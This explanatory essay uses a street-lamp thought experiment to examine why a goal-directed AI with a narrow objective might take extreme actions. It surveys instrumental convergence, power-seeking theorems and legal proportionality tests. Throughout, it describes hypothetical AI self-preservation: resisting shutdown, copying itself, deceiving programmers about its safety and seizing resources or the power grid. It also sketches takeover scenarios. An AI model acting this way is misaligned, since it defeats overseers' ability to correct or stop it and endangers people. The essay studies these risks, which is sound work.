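# Proportionate and extreme responses by goal-directed AI: the street-lamp thought experiment and designs that limit impact

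## The street-lamp exchange and the terms it needs

A goal-directed AI system, such as a chess program or route planner, compares possible actions by how well each would serve a goal, and acts on the result. The comparison covers only what the goal mentions, so when the goal concerns one small part of the world, the action that serves it best may greatly change the rest, and the comparison won't count that against it. A response is proportionate when its effects are no greater than the task needs and the task's value justifies them. It is extreme when it has vast effects but brings only a small gain. Some designs that aim at proportionate responses put a limit into the goal, some make the system search less hard for the best action, and some penalize it for changing the world.

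One small example about a street lamp is enough to test most of these designs. It comes from a comment thread on LessWrong, a community blog whose members have long debated the dangers of advanced AI.

### Where the lamp comes from

Alexander Kruel, who writes on LessWrong as XiXiDu, emailed AI researchers a short questionnaire about the future of their field and its risks. He told them he had no academic post and represented no publication. The interviews ran from 2011 to 2013, according to LessWrong user Gyrodiot's index, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (2020). AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) counts 37 experts who answered, most of whom appear to have found it implausible that human-level AI would cause human extinction.

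The respondents in the first instalment, "Q&A with experts on risks from AI #1", were Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories, Tim Finin of the University of Maryland, and the AI researcher Pat Hayes. Kruel asked them for the probability that badly done AI would lead to human extinction. By "badly done" he meant a self-modifying general AI that nobody has proved harmless. Rohrer answered less than 1 per cent, Finin 0.001, and Hayes zero, adding that "the whole idea is ludicrous."

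Hayes argued that a manufactured system would have no feelings about people, friendly or hostile, and no lust for power unless its makers deliberately built that in, which to his knowledge nobody was doing. He pictured a superhuman question-answering machine as an unworldly scholar who likes to be left alone to think. He argued that such a machine would have no ambition and, in any case, no means of changing the world on a large scale. The street lamp bears on the first of these two claims.

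A commenter on the interview wrote, "Narrow goals don't imply limited influence," and added that anyone who strives to keep a street corner at a constant level of illumination "might dislike that pesky Sun going up and down every day." Another commenter, replying as an engineer, said that a constant level seemed unnatural and that an engineer would begin by asking for light "within a broad but serviceable band." With that goal, the engineer would not be surprised by street lamps that double as parasols, but would be surprised by a lamp that plotted against the sun. The objection to this was that the band would not protect anyone, because a capable system would still get rid of the people who might one day remove the lamp. The engineer then proposed a goal that also penalized the use of resources.

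"Narrow" has two meanings in this thread that are easy to confuse. A narrow AI is competent in one domain, such as chess or speech recognition. One commenter gave the experts' reassurances little weight because their expertise was in narrow AI and the question was about general AI. A narrow *goal* concerns one small feature of the world, however competent the system is. The lamp in the example has a very narrow goal and very broad competence. Real street lamps lack that competence, and they also lack a goal in the sense relevant to the argument. A photocell closes a circuit when the light drops, without comparing possible actions.

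If the opening remark is right, Hayes's point about lack of ambition is less reassuring than he thought. His scholar is harmless because he wants nothing from the world. The lamp has no lust for power either, but it does have a task, and something very large stands in the way of that task. William Uther, one of the experts in Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI #3*, had a similar idea. He expected problems "less 'Terminator' and more 'Sorcerer's apprentice'", a story in which an enchanted broom keeps fetching water, as ordered, until the house floods. Uther found such problems less worrying because the AI would in general not be trying to hurt anyone. A commenter replied that he had not considered all the ways such an apprentice could go horribly wrong. An AI without hostile intent would not do harm for its own sake, but its lack of hostility does not limit how much harm it could do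 while carrying out its task.

### Why the sun is in the way

Illuminance is the amount of light that falls on a surface, and it is measured in lux. The Southeast Missourian's *A few facts on lights* gives one footcandle (about 10.8 lux) as the generally accepted level for a downtown street. For comparison, a table in *Illuminance question*, a thread in a newsgroup for users of the graphics program POV-Ray, lists 0.05 to 0.3 lux for a full moon on a clear night, about 100 for a very dark overcast day, about 1,000 for an ordinary overcast day, and 32,000 to 100,000 for direct sunlight. The table comes from hobbyists and is not a measurement standard, but only the orders of magnitude matter here.

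A lamp can only add light to a corner. At night the corner is about 10 lux short of its target level, and the lamp makes up the difference. If the level must stay between 10 and 20 lux, daylight is too bright every day of the year. It reaches up to 5,000 times the upper limit at a clear noon and is five times the limit even on a very dark overcast day. Switching the lamp off makes no noticeable difference, so to meet the target by day, a system must either block sunlight from the corner or act on the sun itself.

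An ordinary parasol would not be enough. It blocks direct sun, but the same table puts full daylight without direct sun at 10,000 to 25,000 lux, and much of that would still reach the pavement from the sides. The shade would have to be more like a closed canopy that lets through less than one part in 5,000 of the noon light, with the lamp lit underneath. Such a strange structure is needed because the target has an upper limit; daylight alone would easily meet a target of *at least* 10 lux at noon.

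### Objective, plan and expected score

An *objective*, which much of the literature calls a utility function, is the rule a system uses to score outcomes and rank its plans. The lamp's objective takes a complete history of the corner over the period in question and returns one number, the share of hours in which the light was within the limits. Two histories with the same share get the same number, even if one includes a thriving city and the other a frozen planet. In these terms, the commenter's "dislike" of the sun means that, among the outcomes open to the system, those with less sunlight on the corner tend to score higher, which doesn't require the system to have feelings.

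A *plan* is a course of action that the system could follow from start to finish. Plans rarely have certain results, so the system cannot simply look up the score of a plan. It has to average over what might happen, and this average is the *expected score*:

expected score of a plan = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome under the plan × score of the outcome)

A plan might put up a canopy that has a 90% chance of lasting the whole period. If it lasts, the corner is on target for 0.99 of the hours. If a storm tears it, the share drops to 0.89. The expected score is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.89 = 0.98.

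A *maximiser* is a system that picks the plan with the highest expected score. The definition covers only how the system chooses, so a maximiser could have any objective, including a kind one.

A *side effect* is a change in the world that is not part of the task. For example, the canopy makes the corner gloomy at noon and kills the plants under it. Side effects change the expected score only if they alter what the objective measures. Dead plants don't affect the light level, so they have exactly zero weight under this objective, and no number of them would add up to a reason against the canopy.

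### Five plans for one lamp

The following sections share one invented case with invented numbers. The target is 10 to 20 lux at every hour for five years, the period the engineer proposes later in the thread. Five years is 43,800 hours, ignoring leap days. The system has five plans to choose from.

| Plan | Expected share of hours on target | Hours off target in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp never lit | 0.01 | 43,362 |
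| Lamp lit at night | 0.50 | 21,900 |
| Lamp plus a daytime shade | 0.98 | 876 |
| The same, plus seizing the power grid and preventing removal | 0.999 | about 44 |
| Removing the sun | 0.9999 | about 4 |

The shares are made up, but each has a reason. An unlit corner is still within the band at dawn and dusk, for about a quarter of an hour a day, or 0.01 of the hours. A lamp that burns at night keeps the corner within the band only for the dark half of the time. The shade adds most of the daylight hours, but some are lost to storms, power cuts and repairs. The system avoids most of those losses if it controls the grid and nobody can take the lamp down. Removing the sun also eliminates the hours in which daylight leaks past the shade. The example stipulates that the lamp keeps its power after the sun is gone.

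A maximiser compares the five numbers in the middle column and picks the largest, 0.9999. It removes the sun.

The gain over the fourth plan is 0.0009, or about 39 hours of correct lighting over five years. Most people would say that 39 hours of street lighting are worth almost nothing compared with the sun. A maximiser would still choose the fifth plan, because only the order of the scores matters to its choice. A step from 0.999 to 0.9999 decides the choice just as a step from 0.01 to 0.50 would. The score also leaves out side effects that don't change the light on the corner. These include the end of agriculture and the deaths of everyone who might have walked there under the fifth plan and, on a smaller scale, a city's loss of control over its own electricity under the fourth.

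The fifth score rests on a large assumption. Expected scores already include the chance of failure, so 0.9999 describes a system that is almost certain to succeed. If 0.9999 were instead the share of hours on target after a success, and a failed attempt left none, perhaps because alarmed engineers would scrap the lamp, the fifth plan would beat the fourth only if its chance of success were above 0.999 / 0.9999, or about 99.91 per cent. If failure only returned the system to the lamp and shade, which score 0.98, the chance would need to be above about 95.5 per cent. No machine has such a high chance of removing a star. The plan is on the list because it is the clearest possible case of a bad ranking, and if a reader strikes it out as silly, the maximiser chooses the power grid plan instead.

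In the comments under his third interview, Kruel raised a more basic objection to an argument that advanced AI systems would tend to protect and improve themselves. Anyone who starts from a self-improving maximiser that takes every goal to its logical extreme, he wrote, has already answered the question. This is a fair objection to the table above. The choice of the fifth plan follows by arithmetic from the scores and the definition of a maximiser, which is no evidence that anyone will build such a system. Another commenter asked which part of the premise Kruel doubted, since a designer who could have a maximiser would probably want one, with an objective like "maximize my company's profits". Kruel replied that most researchers were more interested in tools that extend human abilities than in autonomous systems with lasting goals. He accepted the maximiser as the ideal of general AI, but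 expected any that could take over a planet to come, if at all, only after a long chain of earlier designs.

The engineer in the lamp thread agreed that even a very well-designed maximiser had an unacceptably high chance of destroying humanity. But the engineer had not yet seen a plausible argument that the same was true of a moderately well-designed *satisficer*, a system that accepts any plan whose score reaches a set threshold.

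## Why a narrow goal can call for an extreme act

An argument with four premises leads from the lamp's small goal to a very large act:

1. The system picks the plan with the highest expected score.
2. Something in the world holds the score down, such as the sun or the people who may take the lamp away, and acting against it would raise the score more than any milder plan would.
3. Nothing in the score counts against the extreme plan.
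4. The system can find the extreme plan and carry it out.

If all four premises are true, the system carries out the extreme plan, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt at least one premise. The premise about obstacles is stronger than it first seems, because the sun can hold the score down without its removal being the best response.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, has explained why leaving variables out of an objective can cause harm. When a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only a few of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the result may be very bad for them. In the street-lamp thought experiment, the Earth's temperature is one of the variables the objective leaves out.

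### Four routes from a small task to a large act

Several kinds of obstacle can keep the score down, and changing the goal may remove one kind but leave the others.

The sun is an obstacle only because the target is an exact brightness or a narrow band. A designer can fix this by widening the band to include daylight. With an upper limit of 100,000 lux, sunlight keeps the corner on target all day with no effort from the maximiser. A maximiser that removed the sun would have to light the corner itself for twice as many hours.

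A second obstacle is doubt about whether the goal has been met. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe, illustrated this in a talk at Google with the story Uther had used, the sorcerer's apprentice. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Soares imagined Mickey as a programmer who gives the broom a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not, together with a routine that looks for actions with a high expected score. Although the goal concerns only one cauldron and gives no credit for extra buckets, the broom has a reason to keep working, because its expected score is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, the probability that the cauldron is full. If the broom puts p at 99.9 per cent and still has resources to spare, it can always use them to raise p further, for example by fetching another pail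 in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim. The score cannot exceed 1, but p can keep rising towards 1 without reaching it, so the maximum score does not limit the broom's effort.

An AI with a narrow goal may also have a reason to resist people who could turn it off. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) summarized the argument about the off switch. A robot whose goal is good chess plays no chess while it is off, so it should try to stay on. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this, while some members of his lecture audiences angrily disputed it.

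The self-copying follows from the same reasoning. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains that the loss of any one copy matters less if many are running in many places. Each copy would still protect itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. Omohundro called such tendencies drives in an economic sense, meaning that a system can act against them but lowers its own score by doing so. He also expected almost all systems to protect their objectives from modification and their measuring instruments from corruption, though he allowed for exceptional systems that would seek to change their objectives.

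Mickey cannot stop the broom either. Soares considered the obvious fix, which is to write a suspend button into the score, so that the broom scores by standing still while the button is on and by filling the cauldron while it is off. This gives the broom a strong incentive to control the button. If standing still is the easier way to a high score, it will try to get someone to press the button, and if filling the cauldron is easier, it will try to prevent that. The designer could adjust the two scores until the broom expects the same score whether the button is on or off, but Soares reported that this is equivalent to setting the probability of a press to zero. The broom then leaves the button alone, but it will approve a software update that deletes the button as dead code, or build a helper that ignores it. At the time of the talk, Soares knew of no design that avoided all these faults.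 He added that nobody should run code that would try to resist shutdown, even if they were convinced the attempt would fail.

The last route to an extreme act is the need for resources. Omohundro's chess robot needs computing power, and it would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had earlier imagined a system that turns the planet into computers to help it prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. How much a system needs depends on how long its task lasts. A lamp that must work for one night needs a night's electricity and perhaps a reserve. If the score adds up correctly lit hours with no end date, any extra energy the system can get would raise the score by powering the lamp for longer.

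The commenter who answered the engineer in the lamp thread mainly had these last two routes in mind. In this scenario, the system gets rid of people because they might remove the lamp or close the road, and because they waste energy that the lamp could use later. It then treats asteroids and other forms of life as possible risks, and the rest of the accessible universe as a stockpile. It keeps the street lit at the lower end of the acceptable band for the next trillion years.

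An invented example shows how much of these incentives would remain under a wide band. Suppose the band now includes all daylight, and there is a 5 per cent chance the city will take the lamp down halfway through its five years. If it did, the system would lose the dark hours of the remaining half, a quarter of the whole period. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 of 43,800 hours, or about 550 hours, some fourteen times the 39 hours that removing the sun would have gained under the narrow band. The wide band therefore protects the sun but not the people who might remove the lamp. The system would also still have a reason to seek a last fraction of certainty, because bulbs fail and power goes out. It would still have a reason to acquire resources too, unless the goal had a deadline, which the engineer went on to propose.

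### Does the same hold for most goals?

Omohundro used one robot as his example, but claimed that nearly any goal would produce similar drives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this general claim the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that certain means, including survival, stable goals and resources, would help an agent achieve many different goals in many situations, so many kinds of intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

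Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite list of states, and its action in each state determines the probabilities of the next one. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

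Because there are infinitely many reward functions, Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking one function at a time and shuffling which states get which rewards. A statement holds for most reward functions if, for every starting function, at least as many shuffles favour the statement as go against it.

Suppose, for example, that a lamp must end up permanently shut down, dim or bright. The rewards 0, 1 and 2 can be assigned to these conditions in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them. In the other four, the policy with the highest long-run average reward avoids shutdown. If there were 99 conditions besides shutdown, and all the rewards differed, shutdown would be best in one out of every hundred assignments. None of these reward functions includes a separate reward for staying on. Avoiding shutdown is usually best because shutdown is only one final condition,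 while a system that stays on can still reach many.

The main theorem generalises this by comparing two sets of long-run outcomes that the agent could reach. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one after a relabelling of states, and neither overlaps with the remaining outcomes, then for most reward functions it is at least as easy to find an optimal policy that ends in the larger set as one that ends in the smaller set. This holds for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues apply a corollary to the video game Pac-Man, where death leads to one "game over" state and survival leaves thousands of others open. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to die immediately, even though most of them do not resemble the game's own score.

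The paper also gives *power* an exact definition, which is roughly the best result an agent could achieve from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. In many environments, the actions that keep more outcomes open also lead to more power in this sense. But the action that leads to more power isn't always the one more likely to be optimal. In one small example environment, an action leads to a state with a power of 3/4, against 2/3 for the alternative, yet it is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Seeking power there is a detour for most goals. The theorem therefore isn't true by definition, and it doesn't show that optimal agents always seek power.

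The result has other limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. The proofs cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes completely, while many real tasks hide part of the world and trained systems are rarely optimal. The count treats every shuffle alike, but designers do not choose goals by shuffling and usually try to specify good ones. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they have not proved that superintelligent systems will seek power. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, relaxes the optimality requirement and covers many ways of making decisions, provided they are retargetable, which means roughly that changing a setting can redirect them from one outcome to another. Even so, a result about most possible goals may not hold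 for the goal that somebody actually builds.

The lamp has one particular reward function, and counting across shuffled reward functions cannot show whether that one belongs to the majority. That depends on the lamp's goal and its situation. If the city takes the lamp down to put up a better one, the corner stays lit and the score does not fall, so a maximiser has no reason to resist. The maximiser does have a reason if the city would leave the corner dark.

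J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also considers arbitrary goals, but reaches a much weaker conclusion. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are set by randomly giving each possible course of the world a number for how well it would satisfy her. The numbers are independent, have the same expected value, and are distributed symmetrically around it. Gallow shows that for any two acts in a one-off decision, such as seizing the power grid and leaving it alone, Sia's desires are then exactly as likely to favour the first as the second. If she has n acts to choose from, and her desires can distinguish how each of them turns out, she has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given one, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four.

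He does find some tendencies that hold under the random draw. Under a slightly stronger assumption, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In many sequences of decisions, she is also more likely to keep her present desires than to change them, and to choose acts that give her more choices later. The last tendency has the same source as the power-seeking theorem, since the best of many draws is usually better than a single draw. If a game offers a new prize every day and ends when she takes one, she will probably pass up the first prize, because she would take it only if she preferred it to all the later ones.

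This does not amount to a drive to survive. In another of Gallow's games, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she lives. Roulette leads to more choices later, so an agent with random desires who settles on a whole plan in advance is much more likely to play. Gallow also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion may be more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will pick either.

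Both results depend on treating goals as arbitrary. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Adam Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini take up AI researcher Ben Goertzel's point that what matters is the goals future systems will actually have, which human intentions, training and technical limits will constrain. They make the same objection to Gallow's random draw. If they are right, the general tendency matters mostly to someone who has no idea what a system's goal is. The case against the lamp does not need that tendency, because everyone knows the lamp's goal and can work out what would serve it.

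Gallow finds the desire to keep one's goals the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes even that one. It argues that an agent that abandons its goal does not fail to take the means to its ends. Abandoning the goal serves that goal worse, but it is then no longer one of the agent's ends. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the paper replied that people will probably build systems that judge the whole future by the values they hold now anyway, since humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that are not. The lamp as defined here is such a system. Its objective scores all five years at once, so a plan in which it stops caring about the corner in the second year gets a low score today. In any case, the dispute is about changes of goal, and a crew with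 a crane can take the lamp down without changing its goal.

### Objections to the premises

One traditional reason to expect a system to maximise comes from *coherence arguments*. A person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink, three pennies poorer. An agent that ranks everything by expected score cannot be exploited in this way. According to these arguments, a sufficiently advanced system will not let others exploit it, so it will behave as a maximiser.

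Rohin Shah, who co-authored the power-seeking theorem, rejects the last step. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains his point that every history of behaviour fits some utility function, because one can always write a function that ranks that history above all others. An ordinary street lamp with a photocell maximises the function that assigns 1 to switching on and off exactly as the lamp does and 0 to everything else. Coherence therefore rules out no behaviour, so it cannot show that a system will steer the world towards a goal. Bales and colleagues point to critics who go further and doubt that avoiding exploitation requires maximising at all, at least in the direct way that simple versions of the argument assume.

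Grace (2021) replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments may discourage behaviour that they strictly permit. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* also accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Shah later agreed that calling a system a "maximiser" has some content once one specifies what the system would do in every situation, including those that never arise. He still maintained that, without assumptions about the world or about which utility functions are likely, coherence arguments do not imply a risk from AI.

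The risk seems to depend on whether developers build AI systems that pursue goals. Joe Carlsmith, whose work Bales and colleagues discuss, argues that they will want to, because such systems are good at complex tasks. Eric Drexler argues that advanced AI without goals of this kind is both possible and desirable. A system that does pursue a goal can take extreme actions without being a perfect maximiser. Soares's broom has no time to check every action, so it looks for one that scores relatively high, and it still floods the house. A system will choose an extreme plan if its search reaches that plan and nothing makes it settle for a lower-scoring one.

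Hayes objects that a machine has no ambition unless its makers build some in, so it has no reason to see people as obstacles. Soares would agree with much of this. He called it confused to think that AI systems might break free of their code or spontaneously develop human desires, since a program only executes its instructions. But an example of Russell's shows how instructions can have the same effect as ambition. A robot must fetch milk from the supermarket, and one path is much safer than the other. The robot has no fear of death, but it takes the safer path because it cannot fetch the milk if it is dead. Its makers built in self-protection when they gave it the errand. This argument applies only to systems that plan over a stretch of the future in which they themselves play a part. It would not apply to Hayes's unworldly scholar as long as the machine planned only its answer to the present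 question and ignored whether it would still be running tomorrow.

A comment in the lamp thread suggests that there usually is a reason not to choose an extreme plan. The commenter liked to eat something tasty every day and admitted that becoming dictator of the Earth would improve the odds, but did not bother with the dictatorship and its risks because there were far easier ways to get a meal. Gallow similarly notes that something can be valuable to *have* without being rational to *pursue*. A billion dollars would help him, but he is unlikely to seek it because he might fail and because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to acquire. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources first would be irrational because it would delay the milk.

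Part of this applies to the lamp. The diner stops at the easy means because a coup would take time and sacrifice comfort and safety, all of which the diner also values. The lamp's score includes none of these, so once it has used the easy means, it has no better use for whatever resources are left. Delay counts against an act for Sia only because the goal specifies speed, but the risk of failure counts against an act under nearly any goal, including the lamp's. With a 5 per cent chance of removal, the system loses 1.25 per cent of its hours on average. Suppose it could try to make itself impossible to remove, and that if the attempt failed, the city would scrap it at once and leave the corner dark every night. Failure would then lose half of all the hours, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 0.0125 / 0.5, or 2.5 per cent. A system too weak to meet that threshold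 will leave the city alone.

For a very capable system, the same calculation favors the attempt, and nothing else in the score counts against it. The commenter with the tasty meals partly conceded this, saying that some minds might find it much easier to take over the world, and some might seriously underestimate the difficulty, which would be just as bad for everyone else. Gallow cautions against assuming that the drawbacks shrink as intelligence rises, because a drawback is whatever an agent does not want, and nobody knows what Sia does not want. That caution is sound for Sia, but people do know what the lamp system's score counts as a drawback. The main one is the chance of failure, which greater ability reduces.

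Hayes thought that his question-answering machine would have no means of changing the world on a large scale. The theory is consistent with this, since Turner and colleagues make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible. They also give an example in which only two actions out of an astronomical number lead from one state to two special outcomes, and an agent that learns by trial will practically never find either. Such an agent has more power in practice in a state that offers fewer options, if it can find them.

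Bales and colleagues list several ways in which AI systems could gain the means to carry out extreme acts. They might become far better than people at tasks such as making money, developing weapons or spreading misinformation. They might have only ordinary abilities but, because software is easy to copy, be so numerous that together they hold great power. People might also hand control to them because they are useful, as when a military lets AI fly its drones. None of these would enable a street lamp to threaten the sun, but some extreme ways of avoiding removal require far less ability. Soares's examples were a system that copies itself to the internet and one that tricks its programmers into thinking it is safer than it is. Language-model agents with access to real computers have since taken disproportionate steps, though they are far from able to threaten the sun.

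## What makes a response proportionate

A proportionate response has to meet two conditions, because a plan can have effects no greater than its task needs and still do more harm than the task is worth. Constitutional courts keep the two apart when they decide whether a government has gone too far in limiting people's rights. Their test has four parts:

1. *Legitimate aim*: the measure serves a purpose that the government may pursue.
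2. *Suitability*: the measure helps to achieve that purpose.
3. *Necessity*: no milder measure would achieve it as well.
4. *Balance*: the gain is worth the harm.

A measure has to pass all four. *Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence* (Grimm, 2007) traces the test to Prussian courts of the late nineteenth century, which used it to restrain the police. Germany's Constitutional Court later extended it to legislation. The Supreme Court of Canada set out its own version in *R. v. Oakes* (1986), a case about a law that presumed anyone caught with a narcotic to be a trafficker unless they proved otherwise. The court accepted that fighting drug trafficking was important enough to justify limiting a right. But possessing a tiny quantity does not justify inferring trafficking, so the law failed on suitability, and the court did not consider necessity or balance.

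German cases show how a measure can fail at each of the last three parts. The legal theorist Robert Alexy, in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, describes a law that made falconers pass a shooting examination. It failed on suitability, because shooting skill has nothing to do with practising falconry properly. A ban on puffed-rice Easter rabbits was meant to protect shoppers who might mistake them for chocolate. It failed on necessity, because a label would have protected shoppers equally well. In the case about balance, a satirical magazine had to pay damages for calling a paraplegic army officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". The court considered the damages a serious interference with free expression. It found the damages for the first insult disproportionate, because that insult was one of a series of obvious jokes and had done moderate harm at most. It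 upheld the damages for the second, which had done serious harm.

The test applies to machines only by analogy, because courts developed it for states that limit rights. Under *Oakes*, whoever wants the limit has to justify it with evidence. No judge reviews a lamp's plan, and some of what the plan might damage, such as the plants under a canopy, has no constitutional rights. The useful part for machines is the separation of necessity from balance, since a system could judge necessity correctly but have no means of judging balance.

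### The five plans under the test

Lighting a street corner is a legitimate aim. Grimm explains that German law treats a measure as suitable if it contributes even slightly to its aim, so the suitability test excludes little. The night lamp, the shade, seizing the grid and removing the sun all pass, because each increases the share of hours when the corner meets its lighting target.

The necessity requirement rules out removing the sun only if a milder plan scores just as high, and none in the table of plans does. Seizing the grid scores 0.999 and removing the sun scores 0.9999, so anyone who insists on the higher score needs the more drastic plan. Alexy describes suitability and necessity as requirements of *Pareto-optimality*, which means that nothing can be improved without making something else worse. All five lamp plans meet that requirement, since each plan with a higher score also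 does more harm.

The necessity test could rule out more responses if the list of options were longer. Suppose a battery in the base of the lamp and a maintenance contract with the city could also bring the share to 0.999. Seizing the grid would then be unnecessary, because the system could get the same light without it. The result depends on which alternatives someone has thought of, so *Oakes* requires courts to find out what other measures were available to the legislators.

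Canadian courts also apply a looser test of necessity than the lamp's objective implies. Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1* says that a government need not accept a less effective alternative, but that the alternative does not have to match the chosen measure exactly, as long as it achieves the aim "in a real and substantial manner". A judge might well find that the shade, at 0.98, meets this test, and reject both the grid and the sun as unnecessary. But that judge would already have decided that the missing 2 per cent matters little, a value judgement that the lamp's objective does not include.

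If the target is an exact light level at every second, the loose reading does not rule out removing the sun. A passing cloud or a loose edge of the canopy changes the light slightly, so no plan that leaves the sun in place can meet the target as closely as one that removes it. Removing the sun is then suitable and necessary, and it fails only the test of balance.

Laws have sometimes lacked that last safeguard. Steinhoff (2017) notes that German law in the Weimar Republic allowed the owner of an apple tree to shoot at a thief, and possibly kill him, if nothing else would stop him. Similarly, the lamp could use a gentler method whenever one worked equally well and still destroy anything that prevented the last few hours of correct lighting.

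Balance rarely decides a Canadian case by itself. The Department of Justice names *R. v. K.R.J.* as the only case in which the Supreme Court found that a measure passed the other three parts of the test but failed this one. *Taking Proportionality Seriously in Charter Adjudication* (Armstrong, 2016) describes the case. Parliament had widened the restrictions that judges could impose on people convicted of sexual offences against children, and applied the wider restrictions to people who had offended before the change. One covered all unsupervised contact with anyone under 16, and another covered internet use. The majority accepted that both served a pressing aim and went no further than necessary. But it rejected the backdated contact ban, because the government had shown only "marginal and speculative" benefits over the previous version and the harm was "significant and tangible". It upheld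 the internet ban, for which the evidence of benefit was stronger.

### Putting a value on what is lost

Alexy's rule for balance is that the more a measure damages one interest, the more important the competing interest has to be. He also gives it as a formula. In slightly simplified words, the weight of interest A against interest B is:

(damage to A from the measure × general importance of A × certainty of the damage) / (loss to B without the measure × general importance of B × certainty of the loss)

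A prevails if the result is above 1, B prevails if it is below 1, and the legislature may choose if it is exactly 1. Alexy grades damage as light, moderate or serious and suggests scoring these as 1, 2 and 4. Suppose we score general importance on the same scale and both sides are equally certain. Removing the sun does serious damage (4) to people's lives, which are of the highest importance (4). Leaving it in place means losing 39 hours of correct lighting, which is light damage (1) to an interest of low importance (1). The result is 16 / 1 = 16, so the sun should stay in place.

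Whoever applies the formula has to supply these numbers. Alexy says that each one stands for a claim, such as "this interference is serious", which somebody has to defend by argument, often moral argument. The court could call the word "cripple" a serious harm only because it had a view about humiliation and respect. The lamp's objective gives lives no weight, so the numerator is zero and the formula favors the lighting.

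The scale is also coarse. If the lamp killed one passer-by to gain the same 39 hours, the result would again be 16. For the lamp it helps to have a measure that shows how extreme a plan is, and a simple one is the ratio of extra gain to extra effect:

(score of the plan − score of the next milder plan) / (effect of the plan − effect of the next milder plan)

A plan's benefit has to be measured against the next milder plan. Seizing the grid adds 0.989 to the share of hours on target compared with an unlit lamp, but the lamp and shade account for 0.97 of that, so the seizure itself adds 0.019. The majority in *K.R.J.* similarly looked for the benefit of the new contact ban over the old one.

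Effects have no natural unit, so the following table measures them crudely by the number of additional people they make worse off. These counts are invented, except the last, which is roughly the population of the Earth.

| Step | Added share of hours on target | Added hours in five years | Additional people who bear a cost | Added lighting per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting the lamp at night | 0.49 | 21,462 | 2 | 10,731 hours |
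| Adding the shade | 0.48 | 21,024 | 20 | about 1,050 hours |
| Seizing the grid and preventing removal | 0.019 | about 832 | 100,000 | about 30 seconds |
| Removing the sun | 0.0009 | about 39 | 8 billion | about 18 millionths of a second |

The ratio falls sharply from the shade to the grid. Counting the people affected makes the extreme plans look better than they are, because it treats a neighbour with a street lamp outside the bedroom window the same as someone who freezes to death. A better measure of effect would weigh how much each person loses, and somebody would have to choose those weights.

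The ratio alone also doesn't determine whether a response is proportionate, because that depends on what an hour of light is worth. Thirty seconds of street lighting doesn't justify taking away a person's say over the power supply. If the 832 hours of light were in the city's only operating theatre, temporarily taking over part of the grid might be justified.

### Large, cheap and obedient plans

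Designers might replace this weighing with something easier to measure, such as the size of a plan's effects. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a hypothetical AI that tries to avoid large side effects in general. If its task were to paint all cars pink, it would not use self-replicating machines that kept going after the last car was painted. Designers would not have to list everything that matters, a list the entry presents as complicated and fragile. They would hope that "have fewer side effects" is a simpler idea that a system could learn.

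A proportionate response can still have large effects. Suppose a child goes missing at night and the rescuers floodlight a whole district. They wake thousands of people, disturb the area's animals and use far more electricity than one lamp uses in a year. If nobody knows where the child is, this is proportionate, because lighting a single street would not do as well and a child's life matters far more than a night's sleep. Once the rescuers find the child, the lights are no longer necessary, so leaving them on until morning would be disproportionate.

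The same difficulty arises in Arbital's example of a cure for cancer. The cure would lower hospital incomes and raise the world's population, and people want the AI to allow such consequences, but they do not want it to allow a release of radioactivity when it shuts down a nuclear plant. The size of a change does not determine whether people welcome it, and an AI that had to tell which changes are welcome would need the values that the low-impact approach was supposed to do without.

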